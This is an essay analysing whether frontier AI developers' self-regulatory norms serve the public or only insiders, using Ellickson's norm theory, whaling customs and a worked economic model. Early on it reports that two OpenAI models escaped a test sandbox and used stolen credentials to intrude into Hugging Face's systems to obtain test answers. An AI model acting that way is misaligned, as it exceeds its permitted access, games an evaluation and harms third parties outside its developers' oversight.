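# Whether norms among frontier AI developers would serve the public or only insiders

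## Frontier developers, their shared rules and the people outside

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 there were only a handful. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) named four as the biggest: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, still widely called by its old name, xAI. Meta, which owns Facebook, also builds large models and has joined some of the group's joint efforts. Chinese companies also compete but are somewhat behind.

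Frontier AI developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, but during 2026 several of their leaders proposed that the companies exercise restraint together. Restraint here means any burdensome limit that a developer accepts for safety, such as testing a model, withholding it or slowing its development. Self-regulation means that an industry's own members write and enforce such rules. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt have no say in that process.

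The terms for describing such rules also apply outside AI. Suppose five pubs share a town square. The landlords see each other every day, lend each other barrels and staff, and know by morning who served after hours. They are a close-knit group, meaning its members deal with each other repeatedly, hold power over one another and learn how each behaves. All five stop serving at eleven. No law sets the hour, but if one landlord serves until one in the morning, the others won't lend him a barrel the next weekend. Stopping at eleven is a norm, a rule that members of a group follow and enforce on one another without a court or a state.

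The landlords are insiders, and so are the owners and bar staff who gain or lose with them. Outsiders are everyone the pubs affect who has no part in making or enforcing the norm: the families trying to sleep above the square, the drinkers, and a woman who wants to open a sixth pub. The noise is an external cost, meaning harm that an activity causes to people other than those who decide on it.

Now suppose the landlords agree that every pub on the square must have soundproof double doors, which all five fitted years ago. The families sleep better, but the sixth pub never opens because its founder can't afford the doors. This is entrenchment, the protection of established companies from competition by newcomers or followers. We can't judge how well the families sleep just from knowing that the rule kept the sixth pub out.

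The insiders are frontier AI developers and their owners, executives and staff. The outsiders include the public, the developers' customers and would-be competitors. A case of harm to an outsider came to light in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and used stolen credentials to enter the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI developers. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test, had to clean up after the intrusion. It had caught and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing.

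Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the damage was small, but argued that its size was the wrong thing to look at. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents that was more capable but no better behaved could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but it shows what sort of external cost the developers themselves have in mind.

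### Five kinds of developer norm

The developers have several kinds of rules, which differ in what a company gives up and in how easily others can tell whether it has complied.

A safety framework is a public document in which a developer names the dangers it watches for and promises a response if a model becomes too dangerous. The top risk tier in OpenAI's framework is "critical", and the company has promised to halt development at that level until stronger controls are in place. After the Hugging Face breach, Nolan reported, several outside safety experts believed that OpenAI may have crossed that threshold; the company had not confirmed whether it had. The episode shows a weakness in this kind of rule, since the developer that made the promise also decides whether it applies.

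Developers can also share safety information, as OpenAI and Anthropic recently did. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a large amount of text. Loss measures how well the resulting model can compress text, and falling loss is a rough sign of growing ability. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki wanted the figures to help companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Kaplan welcomed the exchange but had reservations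 about basing limits on loss, which takes no account of the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

Developers can also withhold a model or release it in stages. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models involved, an internal prototype, and barred its own researchers from accessing it. OpenAI said it had never meant to release the prototype, so it gave up research use rather than sales. OpenAI also split the release of its GPT-5.6 model into restricted tiers, and Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks, but Nolan's account shows that US officials forced both steps. Neither step is therefore evidence of a norm, which companies would follow without government orders.

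An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and processes. Amodei compared the role to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to draw them from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had begun work by late November.

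An evaluator with such access may not be able to share what it learns with the public. METR, an independent evaluator that Amodei had named as a candidate for the role, spent part of the autumn examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on them, and did so. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, but have to take METR's word for the rest.

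Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic announced such a measure on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and this delay could grow over time, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. It has also put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei called this six-week delay "very substantial", and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, added that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*.

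Several of these are not norms yet. A company's promise to itself becomes a norm when the other companies expect it of one another and penalize any that break it. The frontier developers resemble the five landlords only in part. They do have some influence over each other. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes for a small pool of researchers. However, developers know less about one another's conduct than the landlords, who can hear music from across the square, because training runs happen in private. Kaplan remarked that developers rarely share data of the kind he and Pachocki had just published,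 and Anthropic's redactions were expressly meant to keep rivals from learning too much. This is why so much of the 2026 discussion has been about evaluators and common measurements.

### From the July letter to December 2026

In June, Anthropic published research arguing that its models already wrote most of the code going into its software, and that the world had no tools for slowing this process if it kept compounding. People in the field call the process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors and each generation may build the next one faster. The public sequence began with employees on 28 July, a week or so after the news of the Hugging Face breach, when staff of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reported the first day's count of signatures in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a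 way to pace AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

The signers asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development, so that the option would exist if the world needed it. They did not ask anyone to slow down. They gave competition as their reason, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

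Only a minority of employees signed the letter, so it can't be taken as the view of the whole workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reproduces the full text, thezvi cites a rough count by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and almost nobody from Musk's company signed.

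Amodei's first essay came out at ten in the morning, Eastern time, on 12 September. It followed a bad week for the industry, in which an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in protest at the risks the companies were running. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what misaligned agents (agents whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended) would do in a group. He proposed three steps:

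1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever the others did.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
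3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The steps need not come strictly in that order, but they depend on each other. An agreed limit is of little use if no company can tell whether the others follow it, and Amodei described the evaluators as the key to verification.

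His rivals replied the same day, and Berkowitz recorded the times. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote about an hour later that "Dario is right". At half past twelve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also promised outside evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI's systems, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a Chinese news report. At seven in the evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that "the details need working through". Only Altman made a specific commitment. The three social media posts did not amount to an agreement, and Berkowitz doubted whether the four men meant the same thing by "slow".

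On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The standards are voluntary, with a role for independent auditors. Amodei signed and told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete.

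In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay, and sketched principles for a federal law. Lotz reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, four days later, is the latest move, and a modest one. Two competitors have now made public a curve that each used to keep private.

### Three questions that people run together

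Disputes over these proposals often combine three separate questions. One is whether restraint would make a catastrophe less likely for people outside the companies. This is a question of cause and effect, and the answer depends on what the companies would do with the extra time and what everyone else would do meanwhile. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that weak. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of studying them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He knows the work well and has a large stake in it, so his judgement is useful evidence but needs checking. Critics such as Sacks reply that a slowdown just lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as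 much as their lead over China, and that beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

Restraint might entrench the leading companies, because if all developers slow down together, their order does not change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei, who called for a slower race, runs the company that is winning it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He presumably meant to reassure developers who feared falling behind, but a would-be competitor could take the same words to mean that no company would overtake another.

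If only one company delays a model by six weeks, its rivals gain six weeks on it. Even so, Parekh noted, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning of trading proves little, but investors did not act as if the delay would ruin the company.

Sacks treated the two questions as one on the night of 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend public rules to private advantage. Anthropic's November delay partly meets the dare. But the dare tests the companies' sincerity, which doesn't determine the effect on risk or competition. The landlords may have honestly wanted quiet when they agreed on the double doors, but their agreement still shuts out the sixth pub.

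The remaining question is one of legitimacy, whether the companies have the moral right to make rules for others, even rules with good effects. Karpf centred his objection on this question, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself even if Amodei's fears are genuine. Some insiders have similar doubts. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of progress, and Amodei wrote in his first essay that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

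The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A person could hold both views and welcome a slowdown, but still resent those companies being the ones to choose the speed.

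## Why close-knit groups make rules that favour their members

The best-known theory of how people make rules without a government comes from a study by Robert Ellickson, a law professor at Yale. He went to Shasta County in northern California to see how ranchers and farmers settled disputes when cattle strayed onto someone else's land. The historian Robert Deal writes in *The Law of the Whale Hunt* that the residents had only a vague idea of the law, and some did not know whether a dispute had arisen in a zone where the rancher owed damages. They followed a code of neighbourliness instead.

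In *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson generalised from cases like this one. He proposed that members of close-knit groups "develop and maintain norms whose content serves to maximize the aggregate welfare" they get from their "workaday affairs with one another". *RFC re "Order Without Law" (Ellickson)* (Lardner, 2005), a reader's summary of the book, collects Ellickson's definitions of the main terms, each of which narrows the prediction.

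The five landlords would count as close-knit because each has some power over the others and hears how they behave. Members of such a group must expect to meet again, and know that whoever has more power today may need a favour next month. The group can be large, and its members don't have to like each other.

Welfare covers everything the members value, including leisure, health, social status and close relationships. "Aggregate" means the group's total, so a norm can leave one member worse off if the others gain more. Two years earlier, in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) had used a narrower measure, wealth. He predicted norms that keep down the sum of members' transaction costs and deadweight losses. Transaction costs are the time, money and trouble that people spend on reaching and enforcing a settlement. Deadweight losses are the gains people miss when they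 pass up a worthwhile exchange or joint effort.

The total includes only members' gains and losses, so a norm that helps members a little and harms everyone else a great deal is consistent with the hypothesis.

"Workaday affairs" are the members' ordinary dealings. Ellickson left out the ground rules of property and exchange, such as the bans on theft and murder, and purely distributive norms, such as a duty to give to charity. Read strictly, the hypothesis might cover how AI developers share incident reports or testing methods, but it was not meant for a decision as large as slowing down a whole technology. The process behind it may still operate in such a decision.

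### How gossip and retaliation select a rule

Deal describes what usually happens when a rancher's cow eats a neighbour's hay. The neighbour doesn't complain, but keeps a mental note of what the rancher owes. The rancher can make up for it, perhaps by doing more than his share of the work on a community water project. If he doesn't, the neighbour tells people, and a reputation as a bad neighbour is damaging in a place where families have lived for generations. If gossip fails, the neighbour may retaliate, in rare cases by harming an animal.

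Punishing people is a nuisance, so neighbours mostly do it when someone has broken a rule and hurt them or a person whose goodwill they need. Members of the group therefore enforce the rules that save them trouble, and rules that cause them more trouble than they prevent tend to lose support.

McAdams and Rasmusen (2003), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model, to show why repeated dealings matter. Police question two prisoners separately. If both keep quiet, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves eight. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve eight years instead of one. But if the same two people face this choice repeatedly with no known end, each can punish a betrayal in the next round, and keeping quiet can become stable.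 Both prisoners gain from this cooperation, but the person they robbed does not, and the model does not count that person's interests.

The Shasta County system leaves out outsiders in the same way. A motorist who hits a cow at night soon leaves the area, and no rancher needs his goodwill. Deal notes that residents call in county officials or go to court only in the worst cases and in those involving outsiders, such as passing motorists. For an injury to change a norm, someone has to complain about it, the complaint has to reach a person who can retaliate, and the retaliation has to hurt. An outsider's injury meets these conditions only if the outsider has some power over a member, as a big customer or a legislature might.

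The same goes for the five pubs on the square. A family kept awake by the noise can't punish the landlords by refusing to lend them barrels, as the landlords can punish each other. If the landlords all close at eleven, Ellickson's theory suggests that this suits them, perhaps because it spares them a costly contest to stay open latest. The family benefits only by luck. If the landlords came to prefer closing at one in the morning, they could use the same gossip and refusals to lend against a landlord who shut early.

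### Who owned a harpooned whale

Ellickson tested his idea on the whaling industry, especially between 1750 and 1870. In the second half of the nineteenth century, a whale could be worth $2,000 to $3,000, while the average American family earned $600 to $800 a year. Several ships might chase the same whale. If it escaped after one crew harpooned it, another crew might kill it hours later, far from any court.

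Ellickson argued that whalers were close-knit even though they sailed every ocean. They had few home ports, and in 1857 half of American whaling ships were based in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Captains from the island of Nantucket commanded British ships as well as American ones. When two whalers met at sea, their officers often spent hours aboard each other's ships, trading news, letters and supplies, so a captain who stole a whale could expect people at home to hear about it.

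British crews hunting right whales off Greenland followed a rule called "fast-fish, loose-fish", under which a whale belonged to a boat for as long as a line connected the two. Right whales are slow and fairly docile and seldom broke the line, so the whale usually went to the crew that had done the hardest part of the hunt. The rule was also easy to apply, because anyone could see whether the line held. Dead right whales often sank, forcing the crew to cut the line, and floated up again days later. By then the ship that had killed the whale might be far away, and under the rule whoever found the carcass could keep it.

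Sperm whales are faster, dive deeper and fight back, so lines broke or crews had to cut them to save the boat. American whalers often attached the harpoon line to a drogue, a wooden float that tired the whale and marked its position. The Greenland rule would have given these crews nothing, because no line ran to their boat. Where sperm whales were the most common catch, whalers tended to follow the rule that "iron holds the whale", which gave the crew that planted the first harpoon the sole right to the animal as long as the crew kept up a fresh pursuit. Crews could disagree about whether a pursuit was still fresh, but the rule suited animals that swim in schools, since a crew could strike one whale and then immediately pursue another. A crew could also claim a dead whale by planting a flag in it and coming back within a reasonable time.

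Elsewhere, whalers divided the carcass. Around the Galápagos Islands, the crew that attached a drogue split the whale equally with the crew that took it. The first ship to reach a school could therefore fasten drogues to many whales and leave the killing to later arrivals. On Cape Cod, whalers shot finback whales with explosive lances, and the bodies sank and washed ashore days later. The shooter kept the whale but paid a small reward to the person who found it.

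Ellickson also listed rules that whalers never adopted. One would have given a whale to whoever physically held it. A crew could have waited while others did the dangerous work, then hauled the whale away with a stronger line.

The rules did not match the whales perfectly, because whalers varied them by fishing ground rather than by species. Ellickson could only suggest that a single rule for each ground, suited to its most valuable whale, was simpler to administer. He admitted that any explanation after the fact, including his own, "risks being too pat".

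### Why the same rules did not save the whales

The whalers' rules let them settle disputes easily, which helped them kill more whales. During the nineteenth century they depleted their hunting grounds so fast that they had to sail to ever more remote seas, and Ellickson himself conceded that norms which helped competing crews cooperate had made over-hunting more likely. The whalers developed no norms to limit the catch or protect young and female whales, though such norms might have kept the stock at a sustainable level. According to Deal, the legal scholar R. Brent Walton argued that the industry had in effect destroyed itself for short-term gain.

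Ellickson suggested two reasons why the whalers might rationally have let this happen. One was that they lacked the means to prevent it. A workable quota needs a good scientific understanding of how whales breed, and someone to monitor catches around the world. He thought a legal system or formal trade association would do this better than gossip among captains.

AI developers face a similar difficulty, since a common limit on capability needs an agreed measure and a way to check compliance. Written limits with appointed inspectors would resemble a trade association's code more than the informal norms between neighbours in Shasta County. They might well work better than informal norms, but a trade association also answers to its members. Better organisation would help developers achieve their aims without changing whose interests they consider.

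The other, more troubling reason is that over-hunting may have been bad for the world but still good for the whalers of southern New England. They might have feared that crews from Japan, the southern United States or other ports beyond their control would enter the business. If newcomers were going to take the whales anyway, the New Englanders did best by taking them first. Ellickson concluded that norms which enrich a group's members "may impoverish, to a greater extent, those outside the group".

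Frontier developers reason in much the same way about competitors they can't influence. Amodei said democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If the American companies believed that lead was gone, they might see no gain in restraint even if they agreed with each other on everything.

### Deal's doubt that the whalers had fixed rules

Ellickson got much of what he knew about the whalers' rules from court reports, and Deal (2011) argues in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* that the courts got those rules wrong. Deal read transcripts and depositions from two lawsuits over whales in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan. In one case, he found nothing in the testimony of crews and expert witnesses that resembled a usable rule. In the other, he argues, the court misunderstood what whalers did, and legal scholars then took its ruling as proof that the whole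 North Pacific fleet followed a single standard.

In his later book, Deal suggested that judges made this mistake because the ships flew the flags of competing nations, and a custom that all whalers shared gave judges a neutral way to decide. At sea, captains knew some general maxims, often poorly, and settled most disputes by negotiating what was decent in the circumstances. One British captain called these standards "laws of honor". Ellickson had himself written that the norms were "not tidy", and he doubted that New Englanders followed the first-harpoon rule as universally as the parties to one lawsuit had agreed they did.

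Deal's evidence weakens the claim that whalers' rules closely fitted the whales in each hunting ground, because it is hard to see how captains could have achieved this if they barely agreed on what the rules were. It weakens the idea that the customs served whalers less. In 2011 Deal accepted that whalers settled disputes in ways that maximised the group's welfare, but in the book he wrote that nobody could say with authority whether their practices maximised profits. Either way, their honour concerned how captains treated each other, and they shared a commitment to taking as much oil and bone as possible.

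Loose standards also make it harder for outsiders to check up on a group. A stranger can see whether a line connects a boat to a whale, but can't easily tell whether two captains behaved honourably. For the same reason, the public can hold Anthropic to a 14-day wait more easily than to a general promise of responsible development.

### When a community's norms deserve trust

Caplan (1992) admired Ellickson's book but thought it lacked an economic theory of how efficient norms outcompete inefficient ones. In Southwestern University Law Review's *F.A. Hayek and Contemporary Legal Thought* (1994), the legal scholar Robert Cooter offered an account of how norms arise. He imagined a market in which investors look for partners. Once an investor has put in money, the partner can either cooperate, so that both profit, or take the money. Every partner wants to look cooperative, including those who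 plan to steal, so they all say that people ought to cooperate, and they condemn those who don't. The community ends up with a norm of cooperation, but some partners still steal. Cooter therefore expected norms to require useful behaviour but informal enforcement to be too weak.

His model fits the quick endorsements Amodei's first essay drew from rivals. If every developer gains by sounding careful, nobody can tell from their words which of them will slow down. Cooter made the general point in a footnote that when all the players say the same thing, hearing it from one of them conveys no information. Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access is better evidence, because keeping it would be a burden and others could see if he broke it.

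Cooter thought the duties that norms impose are efficient "in the absence of spill-overs", meaning when the behaviour doesn't help one community by hurting another. His example of norms that fail this condition was a cartel, a group of businesses that agree to keep prices high. Its members regard a firm that offers discounts as a cheat, although customers gain more from the discount than the members lose. The members can sincerely feel obliged to follow the agreement and effectively punish those who break it, and still leave society worse off. Cooter advised judges to look at the incentives behind a norm before enforcing it, and warned that norms that help commerce are persistently hard to distinguish from those that restrict it like a monopoly.

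The spillover condition rules out a general presumption in favour of developer norms, since the reason for wanting restraint is that AI could harm people outside the companies. It doesn't show that a particular norm is bad. A rule that every developer must report break-ins by its models could benefit insiders and outsiders alike, but we would have to examine the rule itself to establish that, and couldn't infer it from the developers' agreement. McAdams and Rasmusen read both Ellickson and Cooter as optimistic about norms that affect only a group's own members and pessimistic about norms between groups.

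In *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, Eric Posner (1996) argued that even the members of close-knit groups often fail to get the full benefit of cooperation, because some members know things that others don't, members act strategically against each other, and moral traditions get in the way of better rules. McAdams and Rasmusen describe related worries that norms learned in childhood are often cruder than the best rule would be, and that people keep following them after conditions have changed.

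Posner also described the optimistic hypothesis as applying to closely knit groups of "well-informed and similarly endowed people" whose cooperation does not harm others. Frontier developers keep secrets from each other and are not similarly placed. A limit set just above the leader's current capability would block the leader's next step but barely affect the others for a while, so each company has a reason to argue for a different limit.

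He did credit norms with one advantage over statutes. The people who live under a norm help make it, simply by approving, disapproving and punishing. That advantage is real in Shasta County but much smaller when most of the people a norm affects are outside the group.

### How close-knit the AI developers are

The developers meet some of Ellickson's conditions. There are few of them, new hires carry news between them, and they have ways to retaliate. If OpenAI stopped publishing its loss curve, Anthropic could stop publishing its own, and any company can criticise a rival in public or try to hire its staff. These penalties are mild compared with the value of being ahead, and a rival that leads the field may not care about them.

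Detecting violations is a larger problem. Because developers train models in private, a company could break a pacing norm for months before the others found out. Embedded evaluators might fix this if the companies trusted each other's evaluators and the evaluators could share enough of what they saw.

Cooperation also depends on a long future together. McAdams and Rasmusen explain why by reasoning backwards from the final round. If two players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for betraying the other in it, so both will. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they will betray each other there too, and so on back to the first round.

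American whalers may have become less willing to follow their own norms as their industry declined. For more than a century they took almost no disputes over ownership to court. Five reported cases then arose from the Sea of Okhotsk, nearly all over whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when the decline was starting. In two of the five, both sides came from New Bedford. Ellickson suggested that the captains saw few voyages ahead of them and so had less to lose by cheating. He wasn't sure, and noted that the slow bowhead whales in that sea may have called for a different rule from the one Americans were used to. AI developers are in a growing industry, but some of them expect that AI will soon build its own successors. A company that thought the next model might settle the race permanently would also have less to lose by cheating.

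A weakly knit group can still have norms. Ela argues in *Law and Norms in Collective Action* that scholars overemphasize close-knittedness, and that social norms can influence individuals' behaviour in large, loose groups, even on a problem as big as carbon emissions. The developers' secrecy and uncertain future do, however, weaken the prediction that their norms will be efficient. They might settle on a rule that wastes their own money, or fail to agree on a limit that all of them want.

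Outsiders don't necessarily gain when a group's members lose power over each other. In Ellickson's theory, outsiders lose out because they have no power over the members, and weakening the group doesn't give them any. If the landlords can't tell who served after hours, the eleven o'clock rule breaks down and the family above the square sleeps worse. Outsiders do sometimes gain, as customers do when a cartel member starts offering discounts. Whether the public should hope that developers are close-knit therefore depends on what the developers would agree to do.

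### Whether moral concern changes the sum

People in AI companies may care about the public for its own sake, and not only because of what it could do to them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic suggests that some do. If members' welfare includes everything they value, and some value the safety of strangers, then harm to strangers also lowers members' welfare.

Economists such as McAdams and Rasmusen treat guilt as a loss to people who do something they think is wrong, and pride as a gain to people who act well. People can feel guilty even when nobody sees what they did, which makes guilt valuable in an industry that does so much in private. The wish for other people's esteem is less reliable here, since someone can avoid disapproval by misbehaving in secret and can win esteem by fooling people.

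The reply is sound, and Ellickson's broad definition of welfare allows for it, but it doesn't give outsiders equal weight, because their losses count only as much as insiders mind them. Guilt also competes with other motives. McAdams and Rasmusen point out that if the material reward for breaking a norm rises while the guilt stays the same, more people will break it. Guilt will therefore restrain fewer people as AI becomes more profitable. A company also feels no guilt itself, and if a troubled researcher objects or resigns, it may hire someone who is less troubled.

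Including moral feelings in welfare also creates a theoretical problem, because almost any norm can then count as maximising welfare if we suppose that the members cared enough. Deal already thought that Ellickson's reasoning about the whalers was circular. The 1989 version avoided this problem by counting only objective costs, but that left out conscience entirely. McAdams and Rasmusen discuss a similar problem with counting people's sense of fairness as part of their welfare. They accept the argument in principle, but warn that people can use it to defend any policy they like, and ask for evidence that the effect is large enough to matter. For AI developers, good evidence would be a burdensome limit that they kept to when no customer, rival or government could have punished them for dropping it.

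A few conscientious people might still change how the rest behave. McAdams and Rasmusen cite a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and three colleagues. Suppose there is a small chance that one player in a repeated game will cooperate until betrayed, even when doing so is against his interest. The other player can't be sure whom he is facing, so his best plan is to cooperate too, and a selfish player can gain by pretending to be sincere. A few developers who would give up profit to protect the public could likewise lead less scrupulous rivals to act as they do. In the model, however, selfish players cooperate only until the game is nearly over. If the developers are right that the last stages of the race will be the most dangerous, the imitators would stop showing restraint when the public most needed it.

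## How much restraint a group of developers would choose: a worked model

Ellickson's theory predicts that a group's norms will neglect outsiders, but not how much. A small model can illustrate what the degree of neglect depends on, though its numbers are invented.

Suppose n firms of equal size each choose a level of restraint from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution they can take), and let s be the average level. With no restraint, a catastrophe has probability p and would do L dollars of damage, so the expected loss is pL. The expected loss falls linearly with s, to pL(1 − s), so full restraint by every firm removes the risk.

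Restraint at level s costs the firms cs²/2 in total, where c measures how expensive precautions are. Adding a little more restraint costs cs per unit, so further precautions become more expensive as restraint increases.

The firms together bear a share σ (sigma) of the loss, split equally among them, and outsiders bear the rest. For example, a landlord who lives above his own pub has a σ above zero because he hears some of the noise.

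### What a norm changes

A firm adds restraint until the next unit costs more than it saves. If one firm acts alone, each unit it adds raises the average by only 1/n, and the firm receives only 1/n of what the insiders save. The next unit therefore saves the firm σpL/n² and costs it c/n times its current restraint, so it chooses a restraint of σpL/(nc).

Under a working norm, all the firms move together and count the savings to every member. Each unit of restraint then saves the group σpL and costs cs, so the group chooses restraint of σpL/c. The public counts the whole loss, whoever bears it, and would want pL/c, capped at 1.

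A norm therefore removes the factor n but not the factor σ. It stops the firms from relying on each other to take precautions, but it doesn't make them account for harm that none of them bears.

Let the expected loss pL be $200 billion, c also $200 billion, σ one-tenth and n five.

| Who chooses | Restraint | Expected loss ($bn) | Cost of restraint ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 0.02 | 196 | 0.04 | 196.04 |
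| The group, with a norm | 0.1 | 180 | 1 | 181 |
| The public | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The norm multiplies restraint by five and saves about $15 billion. The public's choice would save about $96 billion, so the norm achieves about 16% of the possible gain.

Raising σ can increase restraint as much as a norm does. If the insiders bore half the loss instead of a tenth, five firms would each choose a restraint level of 0.1 without a norm and 0.5 with one.

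### When restraint also raises profits

So far restraint has only cost the firms money. But if they all release models more slowly, they may compete less and charge more. Suppose this brings them an extra profit of Rs, with R at $50 billion. The group now chooses restraint of (σpL + R)/c, or 0.35, which is much closer to the public's level. The total of expected loss and precautions falls to $142.25 billion. In this case the firms' desire for extra profit, a motive most people would distrust, makes outsiders safer.

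If AI is less dangerous and pL is only $20 billion, the public would want restraint of 0.1, but the group chooses 0.26. The total is then $21.56 billion, compared with $20 billion with no precautions, so the norm does more harm than good. The profit adds 0.25 to the group's choice in both cases because it doesn't depend on the danger. With these values of R and σ, the group chooses too much restraint whenever pL is below about $56 billion. We therefore can't tell whether the profit motive helps without knowing how dangerous AI is, which is what people most disagree about.

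Buyers pay for this profit. The totals above leave it out, treating it as a transfer from buyers to firms, but buyers usually lose more than firms gain because some of them go without the product. The model also leaves out benefits that restraint delays, such as a medicine that arrives two years late. If these omitted losses rose in proportion to restraint and reached $100 billion at full restraint, the public would want restraint of only 0.5 in the dangerous case and none in the mild one. Economic models of agreements on quality account for such losses more carefully.

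R might also be negative. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on the Monday after Amodei's first essay and his rivals' replies, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic's own shares were not yet trading then, but they rose on the day in November when it announced its delay. Neither movement measures R well, because a chipmaker could lose orders in a slowdown that was profitable for developers, and Anthropic's delay was not a joint one. But in the dangerous case, if restraint reduced the firms' sales by even $20 billion, the group would choose no restraint.

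### A company can't lose more than it owns

The law is the most obvious way to raise σ, since a court can order a company to pay for the harm it does. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed why this fails for very large harms. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount a court awards against it.

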